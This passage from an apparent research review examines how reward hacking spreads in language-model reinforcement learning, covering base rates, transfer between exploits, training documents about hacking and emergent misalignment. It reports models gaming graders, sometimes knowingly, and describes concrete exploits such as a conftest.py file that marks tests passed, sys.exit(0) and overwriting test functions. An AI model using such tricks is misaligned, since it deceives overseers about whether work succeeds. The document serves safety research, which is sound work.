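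The comparison is rough because the low base rates are uncertain. All six percentages correspond to whole numbers of stories out of 640. If the sample was 640 stories, "Tuesday" appeared in one, "copper" in two and "ocean" in three. One story in 640 is consistent with a true rate from about 0.004% to 0.87%, which includes the measured rates of the other two words. Prime Intellect also gives only one figure per word and doesn't show how much repeated runs differ.

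A word's base rate is also confounded with how well it fits the theme. Prime Intellect chose words that varied in how close they were to the theme, and words that suit a forest story are also more common in forest stories. "Tuesday" is both the rarest word and the worst fit, so we can't tell from the table which of these made it slow. "Copper" and "ocean" had similar base rates and similar times, which is consistent with base rate being what matters, but neither fits the theme as badly as "Tuesday". A better test would match words by base rate, measured on many thousands of stories, and vary only how well they fit.

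The results don't support the conclusion that no level of rarity is safe. The rarest word tested had a rate of about one in 640, and a whole run contains 12,800 stories. A word that appears once in a million stories would have about a 1.3% chance of appearing at all in a run.

Rewarding "Tuesday" also changed the rest of the stories. "Iron" became more common by 20 percentage points, "seven" by 12, and "river" and "whisper" by 10 each, while "crystal" and "lantern" became rarer. Rewarding "copper" had almost no such effect. Prime Intellect suggests that this is because "copper" fits easily into a forest story, as in "copper key", whereas a day of the week fits a different kind of story, more like an adventure than a fairy tale. Chance may also have contributed, because rewarding the first few stories with "Tuesday" would have made their other words more likely too. Either way, the words that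 became more common had appeared alongside "Tuesday", which is a much simpler kind of transfer than one exploit leading to another.

Other runs set a hidden reward for "silver" against a visible reward for following instructions about length, punctuation and so on. The total was a weighted sum:

    total = (1 − w) · visible + w · hidden

The word "silver" spread fastest when the visible reward was nearly the same for every response. It appeared in half of the responses after 38 steps when the model had to follow every instruction to earn any visible reward, which it almost never did. This took 47 steps when there was only one easy instruction, which the model always followed. It took 58 steps with the full set of instructions and partial credit, and 77 with seven of the instructions.

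Normalization would explain this, because dividing by the spread of total rewards makes the bonus for writing "silver" larger when no other part of the reward varies. Special-casing competes more with honest behavior, because a special-cased program earns no more than an honest program that passes, whereas a model can write "silver" and still follow the instructions.

Instructing the model not to write about metals made "silver" spread after 41 steps instead of 64. A 3B model showed a smaller difference in the same direction. Prime Intellect suspects that mentioning metals primes the model for "silver" despite the "not". If so, the prompt may have raised the word's base rate.

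### How many successes a run needs

Prime Intellect's rare words all spread, but a rare behavior can also die out. In *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026) trained small models from scratch on a text game. In one case, a key usually opens a chest but sometimes jams, and after two failures the better choice is to try the other tool, such as a hammer. The team wrote all the pretraining data, so it could set how often this switch appeared, from one in 23 such decisions down to one in 23,000.

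When the switch appeared in at most one in 232 decisions, none of 90 runs learned it. Training instead cut its probability by a quarter to a half. This is presumably because a network shares weights across decisions, so the many rewards for using the key elsewhere made the key more likely here too. A model with a separate score for every decision would not make the switch rarer on average, since the switch was the better choice and so had a positive advantage.

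The best predictor of success was the number of groups expected to contain at least one winning switch, which the team calculated before training. A run's chance of learning the switch was 10% at about 10 such groups, 50% at about 35, and 90% at about 80. A single rewarded success is therefore enough to update the model but seldom enough to make the behavior common. The threshold of 35 is specific to this game and training setup. With four or eight times the original budget, 15 of 20 runs learned the switch that had appeared in one of 232 decisions, almost exactly as many as predicted from the expected number of groups, so a behavior that a model doesn't learn in training may just need a longer run.

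Even these tiny models learned a general habit of trying the other tool after a failure, rather than learning each case separately. Of 210 runs, 138 produced models that switched for none of the game's nine test rules, and 53 produced models that switched for all nine. In one run, the model never tried the alternative tool for a particular rule during training, yet its probability of switching there rose by 93 percentage points. Successes on any rule strengthened the habit, so its overall base rate mattered more than the base rate of any one switch. The same could be true of exploits. A model may almost never special-case one particular problem, but special-case often enough across thousands of problems for the habit to grow.

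### Predicting when an exploit takes over

Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) studied this in *SimHack*, using 325 training runs of two Qwen3 models (0.6 and 4 billion weights) on programming problems. In most runs, a loophole let the model write its own version of the function that tests its code. In 20 runs, the model could instead pass by fitting only the examples in the prompt. They defined onset as the first step at which at least half of the rollouts hacked.

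The initial hacking rate did not by itself determine when onset came. One starting model hacked more often than another before training but took substantially longer to reach the threshold. Changing the learning rate, the order of the problems or the number of rollouts per problem also changed when onset came, even with the same starting model. This is compatible with the formula, in which the base rate is only one factor. Reward reinforces hacking more strongly in a model that hacks mainly on problems it can't solve than in one that hacks equally often on problems it can.

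In Deng and colleagues' experiments, more rollouts per problem could make the onset earlier, whereas Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues found that larger groups made learning a rare action less likely. The results differ because Deng and colleagues kept the number of problems per step fixed, so larger groups increased the total number of attempts. The second team kept that total fixed in their text game, so larger groups meant fewer of them.

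SimHack itself is a simulator that predicts onset without running the training. For each problem it tracks the probabilities of a correct solution, a hack and anything else. At each step it draws outcomes from these probabilities, weights them by their reward relative to the group, and updates the log-odds of every problem. Leaving out a smoothing term, the rule is

    Δ_next = (1 + ηA) · Δ + ηb

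where Δ is how far training has moved the log-odds of a behavior on one problem, and η is the learning rate. A scales the change so far, b adds a new change, and both depend on the outcomes across the whole batch. The simulator gives each problem and behavior one short list of numbers for its influence on others and another for how others influence it. Multiplying the sender's list by the receiver's, entry by entry, and adding up the products gives the strength of the effect. A rewarded hack on one problem can thus raise the chance of hacking on a problem that isn't in the batch.

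Deng and colleagues fitted these numbers to ten runs of the smaller model, then used the simulator to predict the larger model's median onset for eight new training setups, with an average error of 11.3%. Estimating the median from five real runs of each setup gave an average error of 23.5%. One setup has zero error under both methods, probably because hacking never took over and every run got the same default value. Without that setup, the simulator's average error is about 12.9%, still lower than the 26.9% or so from real runs.

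The researchers also used the simulator to choose problem orders that would delay hacking. In real training, hacking began 96.6% later on average than with four ordinary orders. It tended to begin earlier when easy problems came first, possibly because the hard ones were then grouped late in training, when few honest solutions were left to compete with hacks.

The simulator's accuracy makes it plausible that hacks spread from problem to problem, but the main comparison was between the simulator and real runs. Measuring how much the cross-problem terms contribute would require a simulator without them. The spread of one exploit to new problems is also weak evidence about whether a mild exploit leads to a more serious one.

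### How much sampling explains

An exploit that starts out in about one in a few hundred rollouts can become dominant without help from related ideas. "Copper" did so in 45 steps. A sharp rise in such an exploit after a long flat stretch therefore doesn't show that the model has generalized from something else.

Sampling is too slow at much lower rates. An exploit with a base rate of one in a million takes thousands of steps to first appear. If the rest of the learning also slows in proportion to rarity, as the formula implies for exploits much rarer than one per group, scaling up from "Tuesday" gives more than 150,000 steps, compared with an average of about 230 for the runs in SimHack.

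This gives a rough test for transfer. In 300 steps of 256 rollouts, an exploit with a base rate of one in 100,000 should appear less than once on average. If it becomes dominant in that time anyway, either something else in training raised its probability or it was never rare on a few prompts, despite the low average rate. Researchers can check for such prompts by sampling every prompt many times before training, as Deng and colleagues did with 1,024 rollouts per problem for the test-function loophole. If they find none, transfer becomes the better explanation.

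## Knowing an exploit and being disposed to use it

Transfer can help a model reach a very rare exploit only if the model already has the ideas that make it up, which is the first premise of the reply to the exploration argument. Having the ideas could mean that the model recognizes special-casing when it sees an example (recognition), that it can special-case a program when asked (ability), or that it does so when the prompt only asks for a working function (disposition).

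Researchers test recognition by showing a model programs or transcripts and asking which ones cheat. They test ability by asking the model to cheat and counting how often it succeeds. They test disposition by giving the model an ordinary task with a loophole and counting how often it uses the loophole without encouragement. This rate can be close to zero in a model that does well on the other two tests.

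### How the three come apart

How well models recognize exploits depends on how much information they have. Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025), in *EvilGenie*, found that model judges were highly effective at spotting clear cases of cheating on programming problems. Deshpande, Kannappan and Qian (2026), in *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis*, used longer and subtler transcripts, about half of which contained a hack. On a measure that penalizes both missed hacks and false alarms, the best model, GPT-5.2, scored 45% when it judged each transcript alone and 63% when it could compare several. In *BenchShield* (2026), a model that saw only the task, the transcript and the outcome was right 36.4% of the time, worse than guessing. Whether an action is an exploit often depends on what the grader checks, which a transcript may not show.

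Recognizing a loophole should be easier for a model that is using it, because the loophole is usually in front of it. *BAITBENCH* (2026) planted optional shortcuts in machine-learning tasks and looked for signs that agents knew what they were doing when they took them. Six of the seven agents showed awareness in at least 88% of their reward hacks and still submitted the work. The seventh, Kimi K2.5, showed no awareness in 47% of its hacks. So models use exploits even when they recognize them, and may also do so without showing any sign of recognition.

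The ability to use exploits is fairly easy to bring out. For *Terminal Wrench* (2026), researchers told agents to look for ways to pass a task's checks without solving it as intended, and at least one attempt succeeded on 395 tasks. The disposition to use exploits varies much more between models. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) compares two models with the same pretraining. DeepSeek-V3, whose later training relied mainly on example answers, used exploits in 0.6% of cases. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, trained by reinforcement learning straight after pretraining, did so in 13.9%. The difference must come from later training, although reinforcement learning may have made R1-Zero better at finding exploits as well as more inclined to use them.

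A low rate also depends on the tasks. Claude Sonnet 4.5 used no exploits on Thaman's standard tasks but used them in 1.8% of cases on harder versions with the same loopholes. That increase is too small to mean much alone, but the rate rose in all 13 models.

### What pretraining text supplies

Most of the knowledge behind an exploit has honest uses. For example, the Python testing tool pytest loads a file named `conftest.py` before it runs any tests. The documentation explains this because developers need the file to set up their tests. But anyone who can write the file can also make it mark every test as passed. Similarly, a program that calls `sys.exit(0)` stops and reports success to whatever started it, which fools a grader that checks only that report. A model that learned to program from public text will have been trained on many examples of both features, and on bug reports and security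 write-ups that show how to exploit them.

A pretrained model can readily explain an exploit and still almost never use it, because pretraining teaches it what usually comes next. A request for ways to fool a grader is usually followed by a list of them, but a request for a function that finds a median is usually followed by a function that does so. Few people publish special-cased programs as answers to such requests, and those who write about special-casing mostly criticize it. Later training on examples of good answers generally reinforces this pattern.

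### EleutherAI's test with new exploits

EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group, built a set of about 750 programming problems to study how models learn to exploit graders. The set covers 26 types of exploit, each with its own flawed verifier, the program that checks a solution. A separate, secure verifier checks whether the solution really works. EleutherAI's *reward hacking indicators* describes the flaws. One verifier accepts the text "ERROR_CODE_42" as a correct result for any input, another lets the submitted program supply the function that checks it, and a third leaves the expected answers in a helper file that the program can import.

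A model can't have learned about these flaws from pretraining, so each problem statement contains a hint, disguised as a specification, a log or an error message, from which the model could in principle work out the flaw. Ability here means noticing the flaw from the hint and writing code to exploit it, which is harder than special-casing two visible tests.

EleutherAI fine-tuned several models with ten passes through 371 examples of 13 exploit types, then tested them on the other 13 types. As mentioned earlier, two of these models, Alibaba's Qwen 3 32B and OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B, each found about 35% of the new exploits when asked to look. When they weren't asked, Qwen used an exploit in under 5% of cases, but GPT-OSS did so in about 25%.

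A rough calculation separates the inclination to cheat from the skill it takes:

    P(exploit, unasked) ≈ P(tries to exploit) × P(succeeds, having tried)

If a model succeeds as often when it tries unasked as when it is asked, the last factor is about 0.35 for both models. GPT-OSS would then have tried in about 71% of cases (0.25/0.35), and Qwen in at most 14%. These figures are approximate, because a model may search harder when asked, and a genuine but buggy solution sometimes passes a weak verifier by accident.

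Both models were fine-tuned on the same examples and ended up about equally good at finding new exploits on request. Fine-tuning made GPT-OSS exploit new flaws more often whether or not the prompt asked it to, but Qwen did so significantly more often only when asked. The disposition to exploit therefore transferred from the training exploits to new ones in GPT-OSS, but hardly at all in Qwen. The reply to the exploration argument depends on this transfer, and knowing how an exploit works evidently doesn't guarantee it.

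The results are mixed on the first premise. Fine-tuning mostly made models more reliable at exploits they could already find when asked, which suggests that they already had the ideas. There were exceptions. For example, both models showed some ability to use a standard Python testing tool to replace the verifier's comparison function, but only after fine-tuning. They also missed about two-thirds of the new exploits even when they were given a hint, were asked to look for exploits, and had practiced on other types. A more capable model would presumably miss fewer.

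### The trouble with teaching Qwen by reinforcement

EleutherAI first tried to produce reward hacking by reinforcement learning, mainly with the 8B and 14B versions of Qwen 3. The group varied the settings, the mix of exploits and the number of turns, but the models were very slow to learn to hack, if they learned at all, unless the prompt told them to look for hacks. In one run, the gap between the flawed and secure verifiers' rewards grew about five times more slowly than the reward itself. Many of the apparent hacks behind that gap were honest attempts with bugs that the tests missed.

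EleutherAI suspects that Qwen's disposition is slow to change, which would explain both why it learned slowly during reinforcement learning and why it rarely used exploits without being asked after fine-tuning. The evidence is suggestive at best. The reinforcement learning used smaller models than the fine-tuning comparison, and EleutherAI hadn't yet trained GPT-OSS the same way. The models may also have produced too few successful exploits for reward to reinforce, given how many different flaws the problems contained.

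*qwen3-8b-djinnsdf-dolci*, a later EleutherAI model, fits this second explanation. EleutherAI made it by training Qwen3-8B on about 70,000 documents about reward hacking and about 3,000 on the flaws in EleutherAI's own verifiers. When a prompt asked for hacks and described the flawed verifier, the new model exploited it 2.1% of the time, compared with 0.9% for the original. Both models' exploits were concentrated in the same three types, and the new model's notes call the extra training "a multiplier on an existing repertoire". Training on documents about the other types didn't enable the model to use them. When EleutherAI then applied reinforcement learning, the model came to exploit almost every time within tens of steps on problem sets rich in those three types, but not on sets where they were scarce.

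Qwen models can also learn to hack without special documents. In *Steering RL Training*, where every problem had the same loophole, Qwen3-4B learned within about 80 to 100 steps to overwrite the function that ran its tests.

### Documents that describe a model as a reward hacker

In *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, Hu, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic tested in 2025 whether reading about exploits makes a model more likely to use them or only better informed. They used Claude 3.5 Sonnet to write two large sets of documents, one describing a fictional world where Claude always reward hacks when it gets the chance and the other a world where it never does. Both sets discuss reward hacking without demonstrating it, and use the related vocabulary about equally often. The team then continued training several pretrained models on one set or the other, using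 about 150 million tokens for the hacking world and 92 million for the non-hacking world.

The main test gave the models requests that tempted them to cut corners, such as writing a glowing review of a phone with known problems. In the largest model, the documents about a hacking Claude raised the rate of reward hacking from 4.7% to 9.1%, and those about an honest Claude lowered it to 3.5%. In a Haiku model (Anthropic's small model line), the hacking documents raised the rate from 4.1% to 7.2%, and the honest ones lowered it to 2.9%. The hacking documents didn't increase reward hacking in one mid-sized model, and the team doesn't know why.

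The documents changed the models' reasoning more than their behavior. Before this training, the largest model reasoned explicitly about maximizing reward in 0.5% of its responses. The rate rose to 7.3% after training on documents that describe Claude as hacking, and to 2.2% after training on documents that describe it as honest. The honest documents probably raised the rate because some of them argue that following the user's intent is the best way to maximize reward.

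A test with Python problems comes closest to the exploits in this debate. The prompt included the grading code, with comments pointing out that a submission could overwrite the test function. All the models therefore had the relevant information, so any difference between them should mostly reflect disposition. Haiku tried to overwrite the function in 0.02% of cases without the documents, 0.09% after reading about a hacking Claude and 0.01% after reading about an honest one. Only the model that had read about a hacking Claude succeeded, in 0.03% of cases. These rates are very low, but the rise from 0.02% to 0.09% could substantially shorten the wait for a first reward.

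Hu and colleagues measured those rates after a brief stage of reinforcement learning that rewarded only correct formatting. More realistic training removed most of the effects. Attempts to overwrite tests fell to zero or nearly zero, but some of the smaller differences in sycophancy and corner-cutting remained. The effects were weaker after training on example answers than after reinforcement learning, perhaps because reinforcement learning trains the model on its own answers.

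A weak effect on behavior may still influence what the model learns later. In another experiment, the team trained models to be helpful until they all rarely reasoned about reward, then put them through reinforcement learning with a grader that accepted hacks. All of them hacked more, but those earlier trained on documents about a hacking Claude reasoned about reward much more often than the others. Ordinary testing before reinforcement learning would have missed this lasting effect of the documents.

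### Separating facts about exploits from expectations about AI

The documents about a hacking Claude mix information about how reward hacking works with information about what Claude is like. Golechha, Black and Bloom, in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, come closer to testing the first kind alone. They trained models on about 70,000 documents describing three specific hacks, including the `conftest.py` trick. When asked general questions about reward hacking, the trained models mentioned one of these hacks 25–30% of the time, compared with 0–7% for the original models. But on programming problems where the hacks would work, the trained models used them extremely rarely unless the prompt encouraged it. The original models never used the hacks without a description of them, so the documents did affect behavior, but far less than they affected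 what the models could tell people.

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) studied the effect of training text about what AI is like. They trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch and gave them multiple-choice questions about how an AI would act when it had something to gain from misbehaving. A model trained on ordinary web text chose the bad option 45% of the time. Removing most text about AI lowered this to 31%. Adding stories about misbehaving AIs raised it to 51%, and adding stories about well-behaved ones lowered it to 9%. On questions that had no matching stories, the stories about misbehavior made no difference, but those about good behavior still made models choose the bad option much less often.

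Choosing an option on a questionnaire is very different from exploiting a grader. OpenAI trained a model similar to its o4-mini on the same kinds of stories, then gave it the usual reasoning training. *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports that the effects faded as the tests became less like the stories. When tested as agents, including on impossible coding problems that they could pass only by cheating, models trained on good stories, bad stories or none showed no clear difference.

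Documents may matter more when later training rewards the exploit. Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, trained Llama 3.3 70B on about 56,000 documents that presented reward hacking as an acceptable way to help developers find flaws. When training then rewarded hacking, this model learned to hack faster and more reliably than the original, and nearly every run was hacking after 10 to 15 steps. The documents contained both facts about the hacks and approval of them, so the result doesn't show which made the difference.

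### Whether knowledge needs a motive

The objection in the LessWrong thread was that knowing how to get reward doesn't give a model any reason to pursue it. Some of the newer evidence supports this. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) trained copies of a model on documents describing what a grader prefers, such as one of two equivalent ways of writing a loop in Python. A model that seeks the grader's approval would switch to the preferred style. Given the same information, two unmodified models barely changed their style, but versions that had learned to reward hack changed much more.

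Defenders of the reply can accept all this and argue that a small change in disposition is enough. Suppose a model tries to exploit a grader once in 100,000 attempts and succeeds a third of the time when it tries. If training raises that rate of trying to once in 1,000, every exploit the model can carry out becomes about 100 times more common, including those that training has never rewarded. The model doesn't have to learn each exploit separately because it already has the skill, though the change makes no difference for exploits it can't carry out.

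"Small" here means that the model has little to learn, not that training will easily produce the change. Training on 371 examples of exploits wasn't enough to make Qwen 3 32B use new ones often without being asked. The reply works better for GPT-4.1. In *supervised finetuning on low harm reward hacking generalises*, fine-tuning GPT-4.1 on hacks that did little harm raised its hacking rate from 28% to 78% on tasks where cheating would cause serious harm.

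Training can also stop a model from using an exploit while leaving its understanding of the exploit intact. In *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026) trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen coding model with a flawed grader. They regularly showed it programs that cheated and asked whether each one was correct, whether a limited test would accept it, and why. By step 180, the model was hacking in about 40% of attempts and answered all three questions well for about 74% of the programs. The team then switched to a grader without the flaws. Hacking fell to 3%, but the model's score on the questions stayed at about 73%. When the flawed grader returned, hacking reached 25% within 22 steps, compared with 164 steps the first time.

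That looks like preserved knowledge quickly turning back into behavior, and Beigi and colleagues consider the result consistent with that explanation. But the model was still hacking in 3% of attempts when the flawed grader returned, so ordinary reinforcement could account for much of the speed with which hacking increased. The experiment also complicates the first premise, because honest models scored only about 15% on the questions. Either the model learned much of its understanding of exploits during reinforcement learning, or it already had that understanding and the training made it more likely to express it.

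It would be convenient if some families of models simply had dispositions that change easily and others did not. The experiments don't support that:

| Source | Models | Training | Exploits when unasked |
|---|---|---|---|
| EleutherAI | GPT-OSS 20B | Examples of exploits | About 25% |
| EleutherAI | Qwen 3 32B | Examples of exploits | Under 5% |
| Golechha and colleagues | GPT-OSS 20B and 120B | Documents about exploits, then reinforcement learning | Did not learn to hack |
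| Golechha and colleagues | OLMo 7B and 32B | Documents about exploits, then reinforcement learning | Learned to hack |
| *Steering RL Training* | Qwen3-4B | Reinforcement learning with one loophole | 79% |

Both GPT-OSS and Qwen gave mixed results. GPT-OSS fits the reply in EleutherAI's experiment but the objection in the one by Golechha and colleagues, and Qwen fits the objection in EleutherAI's fine-tuning but the reply in *Steering RL Training*. The GPT-OSS results may differ because EleutherAI's examples showed the model using exploits, while the documents in the other experiment only described them. Another possible reason is that the OLMo models were trained on the documents before they had learned to act as assistants, whereas OpenAI had already finished training GPT-OSS. When Golechha and colleagues described the hacks in the prompt during reinforcement learning, GPT-OSS also learned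 to use them, even though the standard version of that prompt told the models not to.

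## How rewarding one behavior changes the probability of another

Whether a model starts to use the exploits it knows about depends partly on transfer. The second premise of the reply attributes transfer to representations that behaviors share. Examining a single training step is enough to work out how shared representations could cause transfer and what determines the size of the effect.

### What one step does to another output

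Suppose the trainer samples output a on prompt x and reinforces it. The update formula from earlier then moves the weights by η · A · ∇θ log π(a | x), where η is the learning rate and A is the advantage. Now take another output b on a prompt x′, which may be the same prompt or a different one. Each weight that moved changes the log-probability of b a little. For a small step, you can estimate the total by multiplying the distance each weight moved by the slope of log π(b | x′) with respect to that weight, and adding up the results:

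    Δ log π(b | x′) ≈ η · A · ⟨∇θ log π(b | x′), ∇θ log π(a | x)⟩

The angle brackets stand for the inner product, which multiplies two lists of numbers entry by entry and adds up the products. Each gradient is a list with one number per weight, which measures how fast the log-probability of that output rises as that weight increases.

Suppose a network has three weights, and the gradient is (2, 1, 0) for output a and (1, −1, 3) for output b. Increasing the first weight makes both outputs more likely, increasing the second makes a more likely and b less likely, and the third affects only b. The inner product of the two gradients is 2 − 1 + 0 = 1, so an update on a with a learning rate of 0.01 and an advantage of 1 makes b about 1% more likely. The inner product of a's gradient with itself is 4 + 1 = 5, so the same update makes a about 5% more likely. If a had scored below average, the advantage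 would be negative and both outputs would become less likely.

Behavior b can become more likely even if the model hasn't produced it. Turner's principle still holds, because reward never reinforces b itself.

*TraPO* (2025) derives this result for GRPO, and Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, derive a more detailed version for fine-tuning on sample answers. A reinforcement learning step on one rollout is a fine-tuning step on that rollout, multiplied by the advantage. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) makes the broader point that the gradients of many complex training methods are variations of the ordinary fine-tuning gradient. Fine-tuning experiments are therefore relevant to reinforcement learning, although reinforcement learning can only use outputs that the model samples.

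The inner product is also symmetric. *Why Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Enables MLLMs Preserve Prior Knowledge Better* (2025) proves that a small training step on behavior a changes behavior b as much as the same step on b would change a. A researcher could therefore write out an exploit that the model never produces, take one training step on it, and measure how much more likely the rewarded behavior becomes. This would estimate how much rewarding that behavior changes the likelihood of the exploit, without waiting for the exploit to appear.

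The estimate gets worse over more training steps because the gradients change along with the weights. *Linear Dynamics in the RLVR Training of Large Language Models* (2026) deals with this by assuming "lazy" training, in which the weights stay close enough to their starting values that the gradients barely change. Ren and Sutherland make a weaker assumption, which they checked in experiments with language models, that the relative influence of one example on others stays fairly stable. Learning an exploit over thousands of steps could still violate both assumptions.

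### Competition between outputs on one prompt

The probabilities of all possible outputs to a prompt must sum to one, so if some rise, others have to fall. In terms of the formula, the changes on a single prompt average out to zero when you weight each by the output's probability:

    Σ_b π(b | x) · Δ log π(b | x) ≈ 0

Suppose training raises the probability of a rewarded behavior from 3% to 97% on some prompt. The combined probability of all other outputs falls from 97% to 3%, so an output that has nothing in common with the rewarded behavior becomes about 32 times rarer. An exploit that gets the same push as the rewarded behavior becomes 32 times more likely. If the exploit gets only a fifth of the push, the shared features multiply its probability by four, but competition divides it by 32, so it ends up eight times rarer. An exploit needs about half the push to stay as likely as it was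 before training.

Ren and Sutherland observed both forces. They fine-tuned models with 0.4 to 2.8 billion weights on the preferred answers to 5,000 questions and tracked the probabilities of many other responses. Rephrased versions of the preferred answers became slightly more likely at first, then less likely as the model finished learning and competition became the stronger force. Random strings of words became less likely throughout. But the preferred answer to one training question kept becoming more likely as a response to a different question, where it made no sense, because the model was also being trained to give that answer to its original question and the effect carried over.

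This carryover is possible because output probabilities only have to sum to one within each prompt. If the trainer rewards a patch for an awkward input on a sorting problem, the patch takes probability only from other outputs on that problem. On a problem about medians, patches and special-cased programs can both become more likely at the expense of general solutions. If patches become very common there too, they will leave less probability for special-casing. An exploit's probability therefore rises most on prompts where the rewarded behavior stays uncommon, perhaps because there is no half-working solution to patch.

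Penalizing one behavior can also make another less likely. *On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization* (2025) reports that when GRPO lowers the probability of wrong answers, correct ones often become only slightly more likely, or less likely. According to *On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search* (2025), this side effect is larger when the wrong answers are improbable or resemble the correct ones. A clumsy attempt at cheating earns no reward, and penalizing it could also make a working exploit less likely.

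Something like this may have happened in *From Rebound to Remedy* (Wu and Tang, 2026), which let two small models rewrite the function that tested their code. In many attempts during the first ten steps, the models rewrote the tests but kept checks that their own code couldn't pass. Rewriting became less common for about 15 steps, then returned with print statements in place of the checks, so the tests always passed. The penalties delayed the exploit but didn't prevent it, and it returned sooner when the researchers limited how many honest successes could count.

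### Directions for traits and intentions

The formula gives the effect of any overlap between gradients, but not the reason they would overlap. The usual explanation is that different behaviors depend on the same directions in activation space. A direction is a pattern of change in one layer's activations, and researchers can steer a model by adding or subtracting it. If adding a direction makes a model more sarcastic on any subject, then two sarcastic answers on different subjects probably both depend on it, so training on one should affect the other.

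Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, connect directions to gradients. They start with the inner product between the gradient of a training example and the gradient of the activation along a direction v. After some strong simplifications, this becomes

    influence on v ∝ v · [activations(training answer) − activations(model's own answer)]

Training on an answer moves the model along a direction if the answer lies further along it than what the model would have written. One test of this used data that was half harmless and half bad, such as wrong medical advice or insecure code. Removing the examples that scored highest on this difference and retraining made the models substantially less "evil", as rated by another model, and training on only those examples made them more evil.

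Much of the research on such directions concerns emergent misalignment, in which a model fine-tuned on bad behavior in one narrow area starts behaving badly in others. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 bad answers in a single area, such as car maintenance. The model then gave malicious answers to unrelated questions, for example suggesting crimes to someone who wanted quick money.

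To find out what had changed, the team used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks activations down into many features, few of which are active at once. The team took the 1,000 features, out of 2.1 million, whose activation had risen most and steered with each. The ten strongest included one for sarcastic bad advice and one the team named "toxic persona", which is active on quotations from morally questionable characters. Adding the toxic persona feature made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and subtracting it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models.

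Training also weakens some features. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* identifies a feature connected with giving explanations. This feature became less active in misaligned models, and increasing its activity again reduced misalignment to below 1%. An exploit could therefore become common because training weakened whatever had suppressed it.

Fine-tuning doesn't seem to create these directions. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) extracted directions for traits such as "evil" from a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model early in its pretraining, and those directions still steered the finished assistant. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) searched a million web documents for text that activates the features responsible for misalignment, and found recurring stories about villains, domination and harmful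 agency.

To study exploits in particular, Wu and Tang wrote 80 pairs of sentences unrelated to programming that differed only in whether someone took an illegitimate shortcut. They used the average difference in activations within the pairs as a "shortcut" direction. Reinforcement learning left this direction almost unchanged, even in models that learned to cheat, but the models' activations moved further along it as cheating became more common. Scores along this direction separated cheating rollouts from the rest far better than scores for wordiness, formality or code style did. This suggests that the models used a concept they already had, though a correlation can't establish that the concept caused the cheating.

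*Breaking Bad* (2026) tests this causally with a direction that tracks how badly a task is going. On a task where the model cheated 97% of the time, subtracting the direction lowered the rate to 39%, and subtracting twice as much lowered it to zero. The model no longer worked normally at the larger subtraction, so 39% is the better guide. On another task, adding the direction raised cheating from 41% to 87%. These changes, about 3.9 and 2.3 in log-odds, are large for a single direction. The direction does not obviously represent cheating, however. The researchers attribute its effect to changes in persistence, which fits the suggestion that training for persistence could encourage exploits.

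### Why a general change can be easier than a narrow one

Rewarding a model for one exploit may also make others more likely, and the inner product suggests why. Suppose the rewarded behavior has a general feature, such as "get past the checker", with strength 3, and a narrow one, such as "patch this kind of input", with strength 1. Training adjusts each feature's weight in proportion to the feature's strength. The score of the rewarded behavior rises by 3² + 1² = 10 units, and the score of a behavior that has only the general feature, also with strength 3, rises by 3 × 3 = 9.

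If the strengths were reversed, the second behavior would gain only 1 unit. The general change therefore dominates when the model already represents the general feature strongly and that feature has a large effect on what the model writes, not simply because the change is general. *Where is the Mind?* (2026) applies similar reasoning to emergent misalignment, arguing that fine-tuning on insecure code moves the model along an "evil" direction because this is more efficient than learning only to write insecure code. A narrow dataset also contains no examples on which the general change would increase the loss, so training does not correct it.

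Wang and colleagues found some support for this. Emergent misalignment also appeared when they used reinforcement learning to reward bad answers. A reward, a single number, carries much less information than a full sample answer, so they suggest that general misalignment is "easy to specify", perhaps because the model already represents it. The misalignment was also easy to undo: about 140 examples of correct health advice reduced one insecure-code model's rate of misaligned answers from 17.7% to 0.5%. It's hard to see how health advice could have that effect if the model had learned only separate bad habits.

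Mixing good answers into the training data weakened the effect. Misalignment appeared when a quarter of the health answers were bad, but only when about three quarters of the code was bad. In ordinary reinforcement learning, most of the rewarded solutions may be honest, and these may counteract a general tendency to cheat. However, the toxic persona feature was more active even when only 5% of the data was bad and the answers showed no misalignment. It was also more active in a model trained to reward hack that scored 0% on the team's main test of misalignment.

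Researchers still disagree about why training a model on one narrow behavior changes its other behaviors. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) lists three kinds of explanation: a misaligned persona that training strengthens, the intent or context that the data implies, and properties of the training process itself. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) argue against a general evil persona as the explanation. They used the original model's activations to measure how far 822 test prompts were from the fine-tuning data. After fine-tuning, the models gave more evil answers to the closer prompts. The rank correlation between distance and evil answers averaged −0.73 over 12 combinations of model and dataset, compared with −0.07 before fine-tuning. Models simply told to be evil showed no such consistent pattern.

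This is good evidence that distance measured before training can predict where the effects of training will spread. The team chose which layer to report after seeing which had the best correlation, but the pattern held across many layers. Also, the distances are between prompts, so they don't directly measure how close one exploit is to another.

Li and colleagues also found that the direction depends on the training data. Fine-tuning on bad medical advice and on bad financial advice produced similar directions (a cosine similarity of 0.77, where 1 means identical), but medical advice and insecure code produced unrelated ones (−0.04). In a model trained on bad medical advice, removing that model's own direction cut misaligned answers from 4.5% to 1.3%, while removing the insecure-code direction raised them to 15.3%. So training can move a model along a few broad directions, but different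 kinds of bad behavior don't all share one.

### A rare exploit with a rewarded neighbor

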